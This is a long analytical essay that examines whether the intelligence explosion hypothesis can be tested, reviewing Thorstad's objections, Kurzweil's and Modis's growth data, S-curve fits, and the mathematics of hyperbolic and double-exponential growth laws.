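A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy proposes a rival law based on chess programs, which need ever larger increases in computing for the same improvement. If intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Its author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds it very plausible that machine design works like this but says that nobody can know for sure.

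These positions disagree about the shape of a curve rather than the meaning of a word, which is progress. Yudkowsky suggested that each side write down its curves and say which ones historical observations rule out, and that somebody then put all the positions into one table. He also identified an argument on his own side that no observation could refute, which is that a superintelligence might always find some means people hadn't thought of. He conceded that an argument that is "impossible to defeat" is insensitive to reality. He put this argument last and said that his case did not depend on it.

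### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad gives the most systematic case against these curves. Following Eden and colleagues, he states the hypothesis in three parts. The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents. Its growth accelerates and keeps accelerating while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. The result is a break in history, after which humanity's fate depends on machines far more intelligent than us. To indicate how far, he cites two supporters of the hypothesis, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Thorstad disputes only the claim about growth, granting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level.

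Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is low, and says such a claim needs many strong reasons in its favour, not just a demonstration that it is possible. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view of what is extraordinary. It gives explosive growth a probability of about 60 percent because such growth follows if the trends behind AI progress, such as the growth of computing for training, continue at anything like their present rates. On that view, the sceptic is predicting a sudden change. But Thorstad questions whether growth will be sustained over many orders of magnitude, and a trend that has held so far is weak evidence that it will.

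Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) give a better reply in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. The two versions need separate tests, though, because evidence for the weak one would not establish the strong one. Thorstad's own claims also vary in strength. The abstract of Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract uses the milder "undersupported". Yet the published paper also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and reasons for doubt don't establish that.

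Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014, but only because the research effort behind them grew eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones, because it comes from the problems themselves.

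People who defend the claim usually accept all of this but reply that the number of researchers would grow too. If each doubling in the quality of AI also doubles the effective research workforce, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. At 1.5 times the work, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. At three times the work, it takes 50 percent longer. Thorstad's chip figures fall on the accelerating side, since an eighteenfold rise in effort over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 15 percent more effort than the last. Chips did not do their own research, so their progress never sped up in this way, and AI software may be much harder to improve than chips were. But the example shows that ideas can get steadily harder to find without ruling out an explosion.

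*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the returns to software research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. Whether this objection holds therefore depends on the size of those returns, which helps make the hypothesis testable.

Bottlenecks are a separate worry, because a process can be no faster than its slowest essential part. Thorstad notes that if nine tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part could be experiments that need a great deal of computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone, but ultimately does not find it convincing. It describes itself as a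 rough research note, so it should not carry much weight. Even in Thorstad's example, research could fit a decade of progress into a year, but it would not accelerate without end, as the strong version requires.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines diminishing returns and bottlenecks in a single model. With the other inputs held fixed, it calculates one return for gains in efficiency and another for gains in capability, and an explosion occurs if and only if both are above 1. This is more precise than either side's earlier claims, because a high return of one kind cannot make up for a low return of the other. But the result is about a model, and researchers still have to measure the returns.

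Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat if they take in too much energy, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He argues that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles of this kind. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near them, and a ceiling a thousand times above the human level would leave plenty of room for a Singularity. No observation could refute the claim that growth will eventually slow, just as none could refute the claim that a Singularity will occur. Thorstad's objection becomes testable only when someone specifies roughly where the ceiling is. The recent research on software returns hardly bears on this objection.

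Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

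How striking the figures look depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A straight line in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. The feedback loop depends on how much better a system becomes at AI research, and chess ratings are weak evidence of that.

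A commenter on the forum post announcing *Rebooting the singularity* raised a version of the same objection that avoids the problem of scale. The commenter noted that in OpenAI's own results, accuracy rises in equal steps only as computing multiplies, and asked why twice the computing should give twice the research. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an automated researcher would work on different tasks in parallel, as extra staff do, rather than all trying to get one answer right. The commenter answered that a company staffed by clones would share one set of blind spots, and that five copies of ChatGPT do not produce ideas that are five times as good. Both have a point, and an experiment could partly settle the disagreement by doubling the number of automated researchers on a project and measuring how much more they get done.

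### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the main defences of the hypothesis overcome these doubts. Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is a single example. Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet his work led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that a case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns hold up over a long series of improvements. The example also compares people's ability to design with the intelligence of what they designed, but the feedback loop needs machines that can themselves design, which Turing's arguably could not. These criticisms seem right, but they leave the proportionality thesis unsupported rather than refuted.

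As a fallback, Chalmers suggests that even if machine intelligence stopped improving, hundreds of very fast machines might do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. That would transform the world, but in his 2010 argument he stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence, so the fallback is a different hypothesis and needs its own test.

Thorstad argues that most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are either modest or circular. Engineers could tune a simulated brain after building the first one, or let an AI read the whole Library of Congress, but nothing suggests that such improvements would continue for long. The suggestion that one clever insight might produce superintelligence is circular because that possibility is what needs to be shown. The reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, though not hostile to him, also found the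 case for a fast transition weak, because unused hardware and unread text can be exploited only once.

Thorstad's last criticism, which concerns history, is flawed. Bostrom imagines a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, and says this would roughly match the historical record. Thorstad replies that the effort behind chips rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But that is the rise in effort per doubling. Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit of added capacity, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. Over 21 doublings, the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, and effort were proportional to intelligence, Bostrom's equation would still give infinite intelligence at a finite date. Thorstad therefore needs his other premise,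 that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware capacity, which depends on how one measures intelligence.

The table lists the premises that a strong version of the hypothesis needs, with an observation that would count against each.

| Premise | What would refute it | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI. | No such AI by an agreed date, despite continued research | Yes. Thorstad grants that machines may come close. |
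| AI beyond the human level follows within decades. | AI that reaches the human level and then stalls for decades | In single fields such as chess, yes. For general intelligence, the measure is in dispute. |
| Better designers design proportionally better successors. | A run of systems in which a 10% gain in design ability yields clearly smaller gains in the next designs | Not directly. Estimates of returns to software research are the nearest evidence, and they are inconclusive. |
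| No bottleneck cancels the gains. | Far more AI research labour, with computing fixed, and no faster progress | Mostly in models, such as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. |
| The ceiling is far above the human level. | Gains that shrink towards a limit under several different methods | Only through general arguments about physics and computation. |
| Design ability brings other abilities with it. | AI that becomes far better at AI research but not at other sciences | Chalmers calls it an open question. |
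| No defeater intervenes. | A war or a ban, which would suspend the test rather than refute the other premises | Anyone could see such an event, but a shortage of resources is harder to classify. |

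## Choosing what to measure

The premises in the table above refer to gains, ceilings and faster progress. Testing them requires choosing a quantity to measure, and writers on the Singularity have tried at least six.

| Quantity | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Historical milestones | Years between great events, from the origin of life to the Internet | How much each event mattered, and every event the compiler forgot |
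| Computing per dollar | Calculations per second that a fixed sum buys | Software, and so whether the machine does anything intelligent |
| Benchmark scores | Share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI system gets right | Everything outside the test, and all progress after 100% |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time | Skills the tasks don't need, and what the system costs to run |
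| Effective compute | Computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it | Abilities that extra computing doesn't improve |
| Economic output | Market value of what people and machines produce | Progress that nobody has yet put to use |

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil measures progress by computing per dollar and by milestones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that biological and technological evolution both use the methods from one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Success also attracts resources, so the growth rate itself grows. A single technology, such as the shrinking of transistors, follows an S-curve that eventually levels off, but then another technology takes over. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, which would give the twenty-first century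 about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

His best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curve upwards. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. He fits the formula

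calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

which implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Kurzweil takes a human brain to perform 2 × 10^16 calculations a second (100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second). On his curve, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in about 2023 and the whole human race's worth in about 2049.

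Each of these predictions has a quantity, a threshold and a date. The dates also don't depend much on the exact estimate of the brain's computing needs, since a brain that needed ten times as much computing would delay the 2023 date by only about three years. The predictions are weakest in linking computing to intelligence. Kurzweil expects engineers to get the software by scanning brains, and he himself calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient," so all of his hardware predictions could come true on time without a Singularity.

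Kurzweil also derives the curve from a small model. If computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, the result is ordinary exponential growth. To get more, he adds spending on computers that itself grows exponentially. Writing W for knowledge, with a and c constant, the model becomes

dW/dt = c·e^(at)·W, so that W = W₀·exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)].

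This is a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. The essay's algebra contains an error and ends with an exponent that grows only as t², but the equation does give the double exponential Kurzweil wanted. In this model the extra acceleration comes entirely from the growing budget, so if spending stopped rising, growth would be an ordinary exponential. The curve also never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite", so his Singularity is not a finite-time singularity.

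The year 2045 also comes from computing, and Kurzweil (2005) sets it in the chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* on the computing capacity of the brain. In a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that by then people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. Kurzweil chose a billion as the threshold, and the curve does nothing unusual in 2045. On the formula above, a threshold of a million would make the date about seven years earlier.

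### The countdown plot

The best-known graph in the book, "Countdown to Singularity", plots the time between events in the history of life and technology, not computing prices. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. For example, the first complex cells appeared two billion years after life began, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil says that this does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. Modis had merged many of these events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and these also lie near a straight line.

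A line at 45 degrees on this plot means that the wait for the next event is always the same fraction of the time left before some final date. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the formula for the canonical milestones as

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. Each milestone comes after about half of the time remaining until 2029 has passed, so infinitely many would fit in before that year. For a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, the formula is 1.886 / (2027 − t). Two compilers with different lists thus arrive at nearly the same finite-time singularity, and it is only a few years away.

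### How hindsight produces a straight line

An invented example shows why that agreement is weak evidence. Imagine a country whose people make one important invention every ten years, without fail, for 10,240 years. Nothing there accelerates. A historian who remembers the recent past in detail and the distant past in outline lists the inventions of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years ago and so on, one for each doubling of age. These are some of the entries:

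| Listed invention (years ago) | Wait until the next listed invention | Inventions left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 years | 511 |
| 5,120 | 2,560 years | 255 |
| 1,280 | 640 years | 63 |
| 320 | 160 years | 15 |
| 80 | 40 years | 3 |
| 20 | 10 years | 0 |

On Kurzweil's axes these points form a perfect straight line. The rate of listed inventions is 2 / (t* − t), where t* is the day the historian is writing. The 2 is close to 2.054 and 1.886 only because the historian happened to choose one event per doubling, but any other fixed ratio would also produce a hyperbola. A historian using the same method a thousand years earlier would have drawn the same line and found a singularity in his own day. The list would have looked the same even if invention had been slowing down, provided that every interval contained at least one invention to pick.

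The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected something like this. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he observed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seemed to shrink towards zero within a few decades, and asked whether this was a by-product of how people allocate memory. His later essay, *2006* (2007), puts the convergence at about 2040 and places earlier events at powers of two lifetimes before it, with the invention of writing, for example, 64 lifetimes earlier. The essay allows each date an error of about 10 percent. For writing, that gives a window of roughly a thousand years, and few windows that long in recorded history would lack a notable event. The essay then suggests that history books may give equal space to exponentially longer periods, as the invented historian did.

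The axes of a log-log graph like this one fix where a sloping line must end, but the slope comes from the choice of events. If the historian had listed all 1,024 inventions, the waits would all have been ten years and the line would have been flat. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, therefore goes too far in blaming the axes when he writes on his blog, The Technium, that any such graph will show a singularity at time zero, which is now.

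Using fifteen lists doesn't solve the problem. Combining them averages out one compiler's quirks, but all the compilers were looking back from about the same date, and two of the fifteen lists were Modis's own. Averaging also distorts some dates. According to a note to Modis's table of milestones, some events look too recent because each date is the mean of a cluster, and his asteroid collision is one of them.

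Modis raised the same doubt about his own data in his chapter for the volume edited by Eden and colleagues. Modis (2025) reprints the passage in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone had told him to add Facebook to his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember Facebook or the Internet in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He replies in 2025 that a handful of supreme milestones should still be remembered, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, which happened too recently for people to have forgotten anything so important.

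This answers the worry about forgetting old events better than the worry about inflating recent ones. Nobody has forgotten the printing press, but a compiler in 2025 may still overrate the events of 2023. Modis's method also adds a bias. He sorts 128 events into time bins that get geometrically wider towards the past, and takes the peaks as his milestones. Two prehistoric events have to be much further apart than two modern ones to count separately, so the procedure favours the pattern being tested, in which milestones get closer together towards the present.

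History may still have accelerated, since the Stone Age really did lack inventions such as the telephone network. But the plot would look much the same whether or not the pace had risen as steeply as the line suggests, so it is not a severe test in Mayo's sense. Records kept under a fixed rule are better evidence, and they can show a different pattern. Bellina and colleagues also plot the number of United States patents, which the patent office counts as they come in. That number has grown roughly exponentially since about 1900, with no singularity.

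Bellina and colleagues warn that a reliable date for a singularity is almost impossible to estimate. Their appendix shows how easily a date can shift. It places the Internet milestone five years before 2020, in 2015, although Modis had dated it to 1995, five years before 2000. A twenty-year shift is negligible when dating the Cambrian explosion but matters a great deal for a singularity expected in 2029.

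### Modis's forecasts and the case for S-curves

Modis uses the milestones to argue the opposite, that change is about to slow down. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes that all the milestones are equally important. The complexity added is then one divided by the gap in years. Nobody has measured complexity separately, so his claim that it is at its peak and will decline is a forecast that future milestones will be further apart, with the next in about 2050.

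Modis has at least tested the idea against later events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he writes that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared, while his S-curve put the next one at about 2033. He has since counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early. But Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. A supporter of the exponential trend could nominate the smartphone for 2008, and there is no rule, set beforehand, that excludes the smartphone but includes the Internet.

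According to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the entire twentieth century if the exponential pattern held. That plainly did not happen. But Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which implies only about six years' worth of progress in 2025, measured at the rate of 2000, compared with the 25 years' worth he credits to the twentieth century. The failed prediction is evidence against extrapolating from the milestone list, but much less clearly against Kurzweil's law.

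Modis's main argument is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, and that growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. An S-curve differs from an exponential by 15 percent only when it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. He concludes from examples such as American oil production that a trend already having a serious impact on society can grow by a factor of at most about 14 before it stops. Kurzweil agrees that growth will level off, but thinks this will happen long after the Singularity. They therefore disagree about where the ceiling is, and a curve that still looks exponential provides almost no information about that. Modis bases his factor of 14 on analogies, including one with tree seedlings, which may be eaten by rabbits before reaching a tenth of their full size.

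Modis's forecasts of Internet use show how badly a fitted ceiling can mislead. He wrote that the boom was over and that American use had reached its ceiling of 72 percent of the population. He forecast that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. He did expect another wave of growth after a lull of about a decade, but about two thirds of the world's people were online by the early 2020s. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil of using loose definitions and unverified data and of failing to estimate uncertainties. These criticisms have some merit, but Modis's own latest data set includes 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, and he does not try to estimate systematic errors.

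### AI history as stacked S-curves

A more recent study applies S-curves to AI itself. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, count the notable AI systems built since 1950 and fit the running total with three S-curves added together, one for each wave of enthusiasm for AI. Each curve has the form

a / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)),

where a is the ceiling, m the year of fastest growth and w a measure of how long the wave lasts.

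| Wave | Ceiling (number of systems) | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 |

The fit has an R² of 0.9996 (1 would be perfect), against 0.945 for a single exponential. The paper concludes that the present wave was at its fastest in about 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, so a Singularity is not likely soon. A count of AI research papers gives similar dates, as do curves for Internet users and for the transistors on graphics chips, which level off after 2035.

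The conclusion is much weaker than the fit. The study counts systems and papers, not what the systems can do, so a machine that could do all of science would add only one to the total. The ceiling is also an assumption, because every S-curve has one and a sum of three must level off whatever the data are. A fit to only the first two waves would have predicted a final total of about 80 systems, but the third wave's ceiling alone is more than twenty times that. The data end in 2023, just before the supposed midpoint, when a ceiling is hard to estimate. The condition "unless there is a breakthrough" also excludes the outcome Good's hypothesis predicts, in which machines make the breakthroughs.

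Jin and colleagues also fitted a log-periodic power law, a formula in which the growth pattern breaks down at a critical date. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of constants. Lower scores are better. The stacked S-curves scored 168.55, the critical-date model 168.88 and the exponential 443.68. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than 2 as negligible. The scores are therefore grounds for rejecting a single exponential, but they give little basis for choosing between a wave that will fade and a curve that is heading for a critical date. An out-of-sample test might separate these two models, but the study did not include one.

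### The same progress on different scales

Even a quantity that everyone accepts can grow at different speeds on different scales, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He notes that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how many it has. But even if researchers agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine how far apart the systems are in intelligence.

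Ord again uses the example of chess, where the same progress is linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent. Both descriptions are correct. If the odds A grow exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then B = log A grows linearly, with dB/dt = k.

Ord shows that one claim about explosive growth doesn't just reflect a choice of units. The table shows the hyperbola from the first section and a double exponential, each next to its base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings.

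| Year | Hyperbola | Its logarithm | Double exponential | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 256 | 8 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 3 | 2,545 | 11.3 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | 65,536 | 16 |

The double exponential grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm doubles every five years, which is only exponential growth. The hyperbola's logarithm still becomes infinite in year 20, because when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Two researchers who disagree about whether to use a scale or its logarithm can therefore still agree on whether and when a finite-time singularity occurs, but they cannot in general agree on whether growth is faster than exponential. This complicates testing, because the growth rates that researchers can observe depend on the scale, and the singularity, which does not, is a point that no real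 quantity is likely to reach.

### When infinity means 100 percent

The agreement breaks down if one scale has a maximum and the other does not. Ord argues, by analogy with physics, that some measures of AI could produce a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used, unlike the infinity at the centre, which remains in any coordinates.

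The mean time between failures is a standard measure in engineering. Suppose a system makes one error an hour, and engineers reduce the error rate by the same amount every year until it reaches zero after ten years. The time between failures is one hour at the start, two hours after five years, ten hours after nine years, a hundred hours a little over a month before the end, and infinite at the end. The curve is an exact hyperbola, but in year ten the system only stopped making mistakes at one kind of work, which a graph of reliability would show as reaching 100 percent.

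The time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR, behaves similarly. If a system has the same chance of a fatal error in every hour's worth of a task, its time horizon is about 0.69 times its mean time between failures, so in this example the horizon would also become infinite in year ten. Real errors are less evenly spread, but the principle doesn't depend on that. For Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length, within the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or need far more examples than a person does, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing.

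A machine that could complete tasks of any length would be enormously useful, and a rapidly rising time horizon is good evidence that AI is improving at long tasks. But a hyperbola fitted to time horizons could be correct, including its final date, without any intelligence explosion. This is because task length can become infinite without the work speeding up, whereas Ord's theorem requires each round of improvement to be shorter than the last.

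### What a usable quantity needs

A quantity that can test the hypothesis must be defined before the data are collected. Milestone lists don't meet this requirement, even when a formula is applied to them. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) offers a "formal metric" that gives an 83 percent probability of general AI surpassing human intelligence. Lara and colleagues chose seven AI successes, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess, and no failures. They assigned probabilities to each success under nine headings, such as creativity and learning, updated them with Bayes' theorem and averaged the results. Two headings stayed at their starting value of 50 percent because none of the successes was relevant to them. The arithmetic is correct, but the 83 percent results from the choice of successes and the assigned probabilities.

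The quantity must also have no upper limit. A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth has to level off even if the systems keep improving. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but in practice the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured. When Ord wrote, METR's longest task took a skilled person 16 hours, and METR has since added harder ones.

New tasks make it harder to compare results over time. If the tasks of 2026 differ from those of 2024, a jump in the results may come from the change in tasks, which researchers can check by running old and new systems on both sets. Computing per dollar is easier to compare over time because a calculation today is nearly the same thing as one in 1950. Milestones such as the first cells and the World Wide Web are hard to compare because they have no common unit.

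Finally, the quantity has to measure what the claim is about, and computing per dollar does not. For an explosion driven by software alone, effective compute is a closer match, since doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord points out that this would be an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and that even unlimited effective compute might not produce good work in fields where nobody can score the results automatically. For the claim that human history is about to break with its past, economic output is closer still, though an intelligence explosion would show up in it only after the new machines had begun to change what people make and sell.

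## Choosing the growth law and deriving what it predicts

A prediction requires both a quantity to measure and a growth law, an equation that relates how fast the quantity grows to its current size. The growth law expresses Good's feedback loop mathematically by specifying how much faster a more capable system improves than a less capable one.

### Powers and the date of infinity

The most common law, which economists use for the growth of knowledge, is

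dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is its growth per year, k sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies its yearly growth by 2^p. With p = 0, A grows by the same amount every year. With p = 1, twice the quantity brings twice the yearly growth, so the percentage growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential:

A = A₀e^(kt),

where A₀ is the starting value. For p above 1, dividing both sides by A^p and integrating (adding up the small changes over time) gives

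A = [A₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)).

The expression in square brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. A equals one divided by a power of that expression, so A becomes infinite when the expression reaches zero, which happens at

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)).

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10 percent a year whatever the exponent. With p = 2, t* is 1/0.1, or 10 years. With p = 1.1, it is 1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 100 years. Adding up the doubling times gives the same dates without calculus. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, for a total of 10 years. With p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and each later one is only about 7 percent shorter than the last, for a total of 100 years.

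Another alternative to exponential growth is the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. While A is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The table compares the four curves, with K set at 100.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential (p = 1) | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
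| 10 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.3 | |
| 50 | 60 | 148 | 1,024 | |
| 90 | 98.8 | 8,103 | 10 billion | |
| 100 | 99.6 | 22,026 | infinite | |

In year 5, the curve with p = 1.1 is only 1.3 percent above the exponential, and the logistic is 0.6 percent below it. Measurement errors of a few percent would hide both differences. In practice, nobody knows k in advance, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. An exponential with k = 0.1026 stays within about a third of 1 percent of the p = 1.1 curve for all five years. Good data from those years would rule out p = 2 but could not show whether the quantity was going to level off at 100, keep growing at a steady rate or become infinite in year 100.

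The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how small an excess over 1 is enough. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n. With k and A₀ both equal to 1, the solution is

A = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 corresponds to n = 10, and cutting k to a tenth stretches the wait from 10 years to 100. As the exponent falls towards 1, the date moves further into the future, but it vanishes only at exactly 1, where the formula turns into the ordinary exponential. At p = 1.001 and k = 0.1, the singularity is 10,000 years away. The bare claim that p is above 1 therefore says almost nothing about dates, and a testable version needs a range for p.

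A model of research can supply the exponent. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The number λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β, which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. But suppose that AI systems do the research and A is their computational efficiency. Then the labour available is L = CA, where C is the amount of computing hardware. Substituting this gives a growth exponent of

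p = 1 + λ − β.

With hardware fixed, growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, p is 1.3. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, p is 0.7, and the same feedback loop produces slower-than-exponential growth. Estimates of the returns to research are attempts to measure the ratio of λ to β.

### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

With a power law, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. This is a peculiarity of powers. Ord replaces kA^p with any function f(A) and asks when the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

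t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, there is a finite-time singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function must also stay above zero at every higher level, or growth would stop.

A law that fails the condition only narrowly is

dA/dt = kA log A,

where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. Doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions approach zero, but their sum passes any number if one adds enough of them, so the climb to infinity takes forever. The solution, A = A₀^(e^(kt)), is a double exponential.

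If A starts at exactly 1, log A is zero and A never grows. Moravec avoids this by replacing log A with 1 + log A. With k = 0.1, growth again begins at 10 percent a year, and A reaches 5.6 in year 10, about 600 in year 20 and a 65-digit number in year 50. This double exponential never becomes infinite, but over the first fifty years it grows far more than the curve with p = 1.1, which does. The p = 1.1 curve has reached only 1,024 by year 50, and it stays behind the double exponential until a minute fraction of a second before year 100.

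Moravec found that squaring the factor 1 + log A brings the singularity back, in year 10 if k is 0.1. The gap between exponential and singular growth is therefore narrow, but Kurzweil thought real growth could fall into it. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, quoted in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), he argued that doubling the Internet's users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each grows only as the logarithm of the number of users. Ord suggests something similar for research, with each AI researcher contributing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. He also warns that a little duplication of work, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would push growth out of the gap.

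Kurzweil's earlier derivation of a double exponential, which assumes an exponentially growing budget for computers, is more fragile. Sandberg points out that the budget in that model grows independently of knowledge. If better technology also made society richer and so increased the budget, the equation would have a finite-time singularity.

The blow-up condition can serve as a precise definition of "singularity". *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) reserves the term for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which excludes growth that is merely faster than exponential. This definition would exclude the double exponential above, even though that curve is more than sixty orders of magnitude above the singular one in year 50.

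### Three models of machines that do the research

The early models start from computers rather than economics. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each unit added to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. If people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all of it, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative before the singularity at t = 0.

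In the version that Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. In terms of speed alone this becomes

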